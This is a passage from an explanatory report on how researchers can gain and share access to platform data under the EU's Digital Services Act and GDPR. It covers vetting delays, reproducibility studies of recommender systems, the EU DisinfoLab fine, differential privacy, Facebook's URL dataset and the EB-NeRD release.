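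Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame their own preparation. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, when it was a legal procedure that needed lawyers, security staff and a data protection officer from the start. They had also applied before the regulators published much of their guidance. Wealthy universities can provide these specialists more easily than small ones. *Enabling Access to Online Platform Data* likewise concludes that the DSA can deliver the transparency it promises only if researchers can meet its strict security requirements.

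The regulators have reasons to be strict. The Irish Law Reform Commission's revised text of the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009) requires a platform to provide the data once the regulator has issued a reasoned request. A poorly documented request would expose the people in the logs and be easy for the platform to challenge in court. Ireland also handles applications for most of the largest platforms, so each incomplete application delays others.

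Researchers disagree about what the delays mean. Global Partners Digital considers slow vetting one of the weaknesses that may limit Article 40's effectiveness. De Vreese and Tromble, in *Moving targets, moving politics*, interpret the delays and legal resistance as evidence that binding rules have begun to threaten platforms' power, and advise against redesigning the system under pressure. Both could be right, but a team with a two-year grant may run out of money before the system improves.

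If a platform refuses a valid request, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Researchers may not be able to sue the platform themselves. Peers notes that the courts have not settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA.

### What counts as "data"

The DSA does not define "data", and platforms have argued for narrow meanings. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) analysed ten submissions, covering 15 of the 25 services then designated, to the consultation on the delegated regulation, as well as the data catalogues that platforms later published. Amazon and Booking.com wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta argued that platforms should not have to create new data, for example by building new logging systems, and questioned whether researchers were competent to handle what they received.

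In the catalogues, Meta and Google linked to existing datasets and interfaces. TikTok listed mainly numerical measures. The online fashion retailer Zalando offered the widest range, including results of tests on its users and documents about content moderation. Annabell concludes that platforms tend to reduce "data" to predefined, anonymised aggregates, which particularly disadvantages qualitative research.

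Platforms justify these limits partly by citing the sensitivity of the data and the risk that researchers will mishandle them. That risk has a precedent, since the data that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used for political campaigns came from a Facebook app built by an academic. TikTok also remains responsible under the GDPR for what it discloses. Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell such data. That weakens the claim that the data are too sensitive to share, but does not show that every research team can keep them safe.

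Platforms have a better argument under the GDPR. Since anonymised data are the first choice under Article 89, the TikTok team could not demand individual logs if averages per age group would answer its question. But averages would be enough only if the team trusted TikTok to decide which videos were political, remove advertisements correctly and choose which accounts to include, and a study meant to check TikTok cannot take all of this on trust.

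The delegated regulation also supports access to individual records. Recital 13 lists data that researchers can request, including individual users' exposure to content, their engagement histories and the data used to personalise recommendations. Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale argue for a broad reading of the right of access in *Seeing in the dark* (2026). Recital 13 does not guarantee access to such records in every study, but it makes it hard to argue that "data" means only aggregates.

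### Checking a result from vetted data

A second team cannot simply ask the first for TikTok's logs. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to prevent researchers from sharing the data outside their team, even with peer reviewers. Vetted status also covers only the named researchers and one project, so the second team would have to apply separately, with its own proof of affiliation, risk assessment and legal basis, and wait for a decision.

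An applicant seeking data to check a published result would also have to show that the check contributes to understanding a systemic risk. This should be possible, because a wrong estimate of political content would mislead regulators about that risk. But the delegated regulation does not address this, and applicants cannot yet cite an approved request as a precedent.

Even a successful second application might not produce the same records, because TikTok could draw a different random sample or might have deleted the old logs. To reduce this problem, the first team can ask the regulator to require TikTok or the operator of the secure environment to keep an unchanged copy of the extract until a fixed date. The team could also include a researcher from another university in the original application to rerun the analysis independently. That researcher would need to meet the same conditions as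 the other applicants, and the universities would need an agreement on security and liability.

The regulator must publish an overview of each reasoned request on the DSA data access portal, with the research topic, the platform, a description of the data and the conditions of access. According to recital 20, this should help other researchers write relevant applications and reduce the number of amendment requests. A second team could use the overview to replicate an election study by requesting the same fields for a later election.

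The overview is much less useful for reproducing the original result. It does not have to name the researchers or include their code, sampling rules, or reasons for needing each field. The first team should publish these itself, along with its list of political videos, as far as the conditions of access allow. Unsuccessful applications produce no overview, so later applicants cannot see from the portal which requests regulators considered excessive.

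## Sharing data so that others can check the results

Researchers who doubt the TikTok team's estimate will ask to see the 400 donated histories. The team can decide who sees them, but it is not allowed to share logs it obtains through the DSA.

### What checking has found

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, tried to reproduce 18 papers from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 that proposed recommenders built on neural networks. Where the authors had not published their code or data, the researchers wrote to them and waited 30 days. They counted a paper as reproducible if its code ran with minimal changes and they could obtain at least one of its datasets, split into training and test data as in the original. Only seven papers met both conditions. Papers that relied solely on company data, or on data that their authors had scraped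 and not shared, could not meet the second.

The researchers then compared the seven systems with carefully tuned simple methods, which often beat six of them. On ratings from the review site Epinions, recommending the most popular items to everyone worked best. This method put the item the researchers had held back among its first five suggestions for 54% of users, against 42% for the neural system. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), an extended study, found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural systems.

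In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) examined 13 papers on recommenders that try to infer what a user currently wants. They got the code of five to run, almost the same proportion as in 2019, and each of the five was beaten by at least one traditional method.

One of those five papers shows why checkers need the data as well as the code, because its shared files had a problem that nobody could have found from the article or the code alone. When Shehzad and colleagues ran the paper's code on music-listening records, one accuracy score was more than twice as high as in the article. They inspected the shared files and found that training and test data overlapped for 17,290 of 23,566 users, so the system had already seen some of the answers.

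These studies examine new algorithms, and they attribute the problems to weak comparisons and poor tuning as well as missing data. They do not measure how often audits of real feeds go wrong. But audits can go wrong in similar ways, for example if a script counts some videos twice.

Open data also influence which questions researchers ask. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) surveyed 51 papers from the reproducibility track of the field's main conference. Most relied on a few families of public datasets, mainly MovieLens, Amazon and LastFM, which cover films, shopping and music. Researchers who reproduced an earlier study usually added algorithms or measures but kept its datasets. A result that is easy to reproduce on MovieLens may therefore reveal little about a video feed. Even in this track, 29 of the 50 papers that Said and Bellogín analysed did not report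 how they had split their data.

Research funders want more data to be open. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, follows the rule "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Grant holders must deposit their data in a trusted repository and give everyone access unless they have a reason to restrict it, such as data protection law. They explain that reason in a data management plan. The TikTok team can therefore withhold the histories under this rule, but privacy is not a reason to withhold its code or labelling instructions.

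### The EU DisinfoLab decision

In *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), Belgium's data protection regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, ruled on a case in which EU DisinfoLab, a Belgian non-profit that researches disinformation, had published raw data to support a study. The study examined whether a small number of very active accounts had inflated the Twitter debate about a scandal that broke in July 2018 and involved an aide to the French president. It used data on 55,000 users and sorted more than 3,300 accounts into four groups by political leaning.

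Critics attacked the study before it appeared. On 5 August 2018 Nicolas Vanderbiest, a university researcher who had co-founded EU DisinfoLab and volunteered for it, posted a link on Twitter to two of the data files. EU DisinfoLab put two more files online on 7 August and published the study the next day. The files contained account names, some of which were people's real names, and users' short biographies, which often mention their ethnic origin or sexual orientation. One file described some users as close to Russian media.

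More than 240 people complained or asked for information, most of them to the CNIL, the French regulator. The Belgian regulator led the case and first proposed only a warning and a reprimand, but the CNIL objected and asked for a fine.

#### The defence

EU DisinfoLab said it had published the raw data and its method so that others could verify everything, and that people had publicly asked for the data. It argued that it had a legitimate interest in answering its critics, that Twitter's terms described posts as public, and that the exceptions for research and journalism applied.

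The regulator accepted that EU DisinfoLab had legitimate aims in opening its sources to debate and defending its reputation, but ruled that it could have achieved them less intrusively. It could have replaced the account names with codes, removed the biographies and given access case by case to people who identified themselves and signed a confidentiality agreement. The study included a promise to give access only to interested researchers and accredited journalists. The regulator also wondered whether a better explanation of the software that collected the posts would have satisfied the critics, but did not base its decision on this.

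The regulator also rejected the argument that the posts were already public. People who comment on a scandal do not expect an organisation to classify them politically and publish the list, which could expose them to discrimination. The research exception did not apply because the files lacked safeguards. The journalism exception did not apply either, because it requires weighing the interests of each person named, and nobody could do that for so many people in a few days.

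#### Breaches and fines

The regulator found that the publication had no legal basis, breached data minimisation, exposed sensitive data when no exception allowed it and lacked adequate security. It also found that EU DisinfoLab and Vanderbiest had failed to inform the people concerned. It reprimanded both, fined EU DisinfoLab €2,700, partly for failings in the study itself, and fined Vanderbiest €1,200.

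The fines were low because EU DisinfoLab was a small non-profit, Belgium had not yet written the GDPR's research exceptions into national law, and both defendants had reacted quickly and faced personal attacks online. They destroyed the data in September 2018 under a bailiff's supervision, but copies of the files were still circulating at the time of the decision. Someone connected with Vanderbiest's university had suggested that he publish the raw data, so researchers should not assume that a colleague's advice on open science is legally sound.

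Replacing names with codes would probably not have made open publication lawful. The Belgian regulator cited, as a guide to good practice, a later Belgian law that lets researchers publish pseudonymised data unless the data are sensitive. The TikTok histories are pseudonymised but sensitive, so a Belgian team could not post them under that rule. Other countries' laws may differ, and the decision came from a regulator, not a court. However, the CNIL, the French regulator, approved the revised text before the Belgian regulator adopted it.

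### Six ways to let others check

The TikTok team has six main options. They appear here in order of how much access the checker gets to the real records.

| Option | What a checker can verify | What a checker cannot verify | Principle it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the records | Labels, exclusions and calculations | Whether TikTok's export was correct | None of the three |
| Give access on application | The same, if the team approves the checker | Whether rejected applicants would have found a mistake | Purpose limitation, through a contract |
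| Open a secure processing environment | The same, with the tools available there | Anything that needs outside data the operator won't admit | Storage limitation, because there is one copy to delete |
| Run the checker's code | Whether a different analysis gives the same result | Oddities that people notice only by looking at the rows | Data minimisation |
| Publish noisy statistics | Large totals and averages, approximately | Individual labels and rare events | Data minimisation |
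| Publish synthetic data | Whether the code runs and does what the article describes | The result itself | Data minimisation |

The EDPB's draft research guidelines let a provider share anonymised data and keep a pseudonymised version for checking results, so the team can do both. The team should ask what each checker wants to test. A checker needs to know which videos a volunteer watched to test whether the team excluded the wrong ones, but not to recalculate an average from daily counts.

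#### Access on application

An offer to share data "on request" is of little use unless somebody has a duty to answer requests. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, asked for the data behind 1,792 biomedical articles whose authors had offered to share it. They received data for 122 articles, or 6.8%.

The original team also has an interest in refusing its critics access to the data, so a data archive or an independent committee should decide on requests under published criteria and give reasons when it refuses. The contract with the checker can limit the use of the data to verification, prohibit re-identification and set a deletion date. The university cannot easily confirm that the checker has kept to these terms, which is the main weakness of sending out copies.

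#### A secure environment

A secure environment largely removes that weakness, because checkers work on the university's system and take away only results that staff have reviewed. They can still memorise or photograph what they see, so they also need a confidentiality agreement.

An independent reviewer, rather than a rival researcher, can check the results. *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues, 2019) describes how the certification service cascad does this in France, by sending a reviewer into a secure system that holds confidential official data. The reviewer reruns the authors' code and certifies whether it produces the published results. The certificate is useful evidence against coding errors, but it does not show that the authors chose a sensible analysis.

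#### Running the checker's code

A university can also keep the records to itself and run code that others send. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English patient records, uses this approach. Researchers write their code using dummy data, the platform runs it on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them. The platform also publishes a log of the runs.

For the TikTok study, an outsider could send a script that drops every video from the day of a televised debate and recalculates the average, without seeing any viewing histories. Staff have to read the script first, because a few lines could print a volunteer's whole history. They also have to compare requests, because an average over 400 people and another over 399 of the same people together reveal the remaining person's figure.

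### Noisy statistics

Adding random noise protects people against such comparisons, and differential privacy is the standard way to decide how much noise to add. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that are identical except for one person's data, and M is the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

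P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so one person's data can make any published result at most 1.65 times as likely. This limit holds whatever else an attacker knows, a major advantage over removing names.

For a count, such as how many people saw a video, one person can change the answer by at most 1. The publisher can meet the condition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.5 the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is √2 × 2, or about 2.8. If 10,000 people saw the video, an error of 2.8 is negligible, at about 0.03% of the count. If five people saw it, the typical error is more than half the count, and there is an 8% chance that the noise is at least as large as the count.

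The same arithmetic applies to the TikTok team's main result, which is an average of 400 percentages, one per volunteer, each between 0 and 100. Changing one volunteer's data can move the average by up to 100/400 = 0.25 points, so the noise needs a scale of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.71 points. The sampling error already has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Adding the noise raises the combined standard deviation to about 0.87 and widens the 95% margin from 1 point to 1.7.

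Adding noise would make a count for every video useless. A volunteer plays 6,000 videos in two months. Replacing one volunteer with another who watched entirely different videos would lower 6,000 counts by one and raise 6,000 others by one. Hiding this change at ε = 0.5 would require noise with a scale of 12,000/0.5 = 24,000, although no count can exceed 400. Other methods of publishing many counts at once add less noise, but with histories this long the noise would still be larger than the counts.

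Each further release also weakens the privacy guarantee. Two releases, each at ε = 0.5, together guarantee only ε = 1, so a team that keeps answering requests for tables must either add more noise each time or eventually stop.

#### Facebook's URL dataset

Facebook used differential privacy for a very large dataset that it offered to academics through Social Science One, a partnership that Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up in 2018. Researchers waited until February 2020 for the data, partly because Facebook wanted stronger privacy protection. The dataset covered about 38 million web addresses that users had publicly shared at least about 100 times since the start of 2017.

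For each link, the dataset gave the number of people who had viewed, clicked, shared or reacted to it, by month, country, age group and gender. For the United States it also grouped users by political leaning, which Facebook estimated from the pages they followed. Facebook released no individual users' records and added noise to the counts. It added much more noise to the view counts than to the share counts, because people view far more links than they share, so there is more activity to hide.

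The design worked for large groups of links. If a researcher adds up 100 counts of 5, each with noise of standard deviation 2.8, the total is 500 and its noise has a standard deviation of 28, or about 6% of the total. With 10,000 such counts, the noise falls to about 0.6%. Researchers could therefore estimate how many older users viewed links to unreliable news sites in a year, but not how many had viewed one obscure article in May.

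In August 2021 Facebook published a report on its most widely viewed content. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, compared it with the URL dataset and found that the figures did not match. Facebook then admitted that the dataset had left out the roughly half of its US users who had too little political activity for the company to estimate their leaning. It apologised to the researchers, some of whom had worked with the data for more than a year.

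Leaving out half the users is a much larger problem than the noise, and it distorts the comparisons that interest political scientists, because people who avoid politics may read different news. Anyone who reran a published analysis on the same dataset would have reproduced the wrong result. Only someone with access to Facebook's original records could have traced the mistake. Giglietto detected it because a second set of figures happened to exist.

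The TikTok team could make a similar mistake when it turns 2.4 million rows into daily counts, for instance by dropping volunteers who saw no political videos. The independent rerun that the team arranges before publication should therefore repeat this step from the raw records.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. Slokom and Larson (2021) argue in *Doing Data Right* that synthetic data could make recommender research more open without researchers having to release the original data. They also explain that such data are hard to produce because most users have no contact with most items, a few items attract most of the attention, and some users are far more active than others. A generator that smooths out these patterns creates users who do not behave like real ones.

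Slokom and Larson suggest judging synthetic data by whether algorithms rank in the same order on them as on the real data. If system A beats system B on the real records, it should also do so on the synthetic ones, even if both scores change. This standard suits competitions, where the ranking decides who wins. They note that researchers had done little work on it for recommenders, and theirs is a position paper with no experiment.

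The ranking is not enough for an audit, because the TikTok team's result is a number. If 5% of the videos in the team's files are labelled political, about 5% of those in the generator's output will be too, even if the team's labels are wrong. A checker who recalculated the share would only confirm that the generator had copied it.

Synthetic data can also leak, because a generator trained on 400 histories may reproduce long stretches of one of them, especially an unusual one. The EDPB's draft lists synthetic data as a possible safeguard, but a team that uses it still has to check whether people remain identifiable. The TikTok team can avoid the problem by inventing a file with made-up codes, realistic dates and random video numbers. Other researchers could use the file to see how the code works and to test their own scripts.

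### EB-NeRD, a European public release

Some European organisations publish individual records. The Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet released the Ekstra Bladet News Recommendation Dataset, EB-NeRD, for a 2024 conference competition. The dataset contains 37,966,985 impressions from 1,103,602 readers in spring 2023 (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, *EB-NeRD*, 2024). Each impression lists the articles that a reader saw on a visit and which ones they clicked. The newspaper's documentation explains how it treated each field.

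| Information | What the newspaper did |
|---|---|
| Account identifier | Replaced it with a new number through one-time salted hashing, a scrambling method that uses a random value |
| Postcode | Reduced it to one of five types of area |
| Age | Reduced it to a ten-year band |
| Order of articles on the page | Shuffled it |
| Readers with fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 clicks in three weeks | Left them out |
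| Gender, where the reader had given it | Kept it |
| Device and subscription status | Kept them |
| Time of each visit and click | Kept it to the second |
| Reading time and how far the reader scrolled | Kept them |
| Clicks over the previous 21 days | Kept them |

The newspaper made the personal details readers had given it less precise but kept almost all the data on their behaviour. This helps prevent someone who knows only a reader's age and town from identifying them, but it offers much less protection against someone who knows when the reader visited the site.

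By a rough calculation, knowing the minutes of two or three visits can be enough to single out a reader. The data cover three weeks, with about 21 impressions per second, or 1,260 per minute. If readers' visits were independent and spread evenly, a colleague who knew the minute of one visit would find about 1,260 matching readers. With two known minutes, only one or two other readers would match by chance, and with three, almost certainly none. The real numbers are higher because visits cluster at busy times, but the colleague may also know which article the reader opened.

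The documentation calls the new identifiers "anonymized", but the dataset would probably not count as anonymous under the EDPB's 2026 draft on anonymisation. Long click histories are usually unique, and Ekstra Bladet could match them with its own server logs if it still has them. The newspaper's categories include crime as well as sex and relationships, so a reader's history could be embarrassing or sensitive. The dataset's release predates both *EDPS v SRB* and the draft. The calculation does not show that anyone has identified a reader.

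Coarser times would have reduced the risk but also the dataset's value, because news goes out of date quickly. The winning team in the competition built features from the timing of visits. Giving an article's age at the time of the click would not reduce the risk if the files also included its publication time, since adding the two gives the exact time of the click. Rounding both to the hour would preserve most of the information about freshness, and each known visit would match about 75,000 impressions, compared with 1,260 when the time is given to the minute.

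EB-NeRD serves reproducibility well because everyone gets the same fixed files, including the full text of the articles. Users of Microsoft's comparable news dataset must fetch the articles themselves, and some of the links have expired. Anyone can check how well a system orders articles by comparing its predictions with the clicks. On a scale where random guessing scores about 50 and a perfect system scores 100, the winning team's best model scored 88.6, and ranking the most-clicked articles first scored 59.7.

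The dataset is less useful for auditing the newspaper itself. Shuffling the articles removes a source of bias for people who build recommenders, but it hides which stories the newspaper put at the top. The newspaper chose a period without elections or holidays, so the data cannot show how its pages changed during a campaign. Outsiders also have to trust that the newspaper extracted the logs correctly.

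### A release plan for the TikTok study

The TikTok team should not follow EB-NeRD in publishing user histories, because it promised 400 people that it would use their records for a study of politics, and the study's main variable is sensitive. The team can share most of what others need to check the results without them.

| Material | Who can use it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Code, labelling instructions and final results | Anyone | Public repository |
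| An invented file in the same format as the histories | Anyone | Public repository |
| Labels for videos from parties, politicians and news organisations | Anyone | Public repository |
| The complete list of video numbers and labels | Approved researchers | Copy under contract, for up to ten years after publication |
| Daily counts of political and other videos for each volunteer | Approved researchers | Copy under contract, for up to ten years after publication |
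| The 2.4 million coded rows | Approved researchers | Secure environment, or the university runs their code, for three years after publication |

The complete list of labels is available only on application, to protect both creators and volunteers. A private person who posted one video about a strike might not want to appear in a public file of political videos. The list could also be used to identify a volunteer, since an obscure video appears in it only if one of the 400 received it. The public part covers accounts that already speak to the public about politics or the news, and the labelling instructions show how the team labelled the rest.

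The daily counts also stay out of the public repository, because TikTok could match them with its own logs. Under a contract, approved researchers can use the counts to rerun every statistical test in the article.

The team should publish its averages without differential privacy. Publishing a small, fixed set of results once carries much less risk than answering unlimited requests, and the noise that differential privacy adds would make the main estimate considerably less precise. Without that protection, the team should leave out small subgroups and refuse requests for extra tables that could isolate one volunteer. If it later offers an online tool for making custom tables, it will need formal privacy protection.

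Under this plan, the university could choose who checks its results. The team can reduce that problem by having a data archive handle applications for access, with a deadline for each decision and a public list of refusals and reasons. The consent form, which already names checking as a purpose, must also explain who may see which data.

A request from TikTok would be the hardest to decide. If the company disputes the result, it has a fair claim to test it, but it could identify the participants from the coded rows. The archive should refuse to give TikTok the rows or the daily counts, and offer to run TikTok's code on the university's system. Staff would review the output and release only totals. TikTok could still show, for example, that the team had counted advertisements as recommendations.

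The plan costs money after the grant ends, mainly for staff to review applications and outputs. A small university could deposit the material with a national archive that already runs a secure environment, if the consent form allows it. The article should also state when the university will delete the raw rows, so that anyone who wants to test a different definition of "political" knows how long they have.
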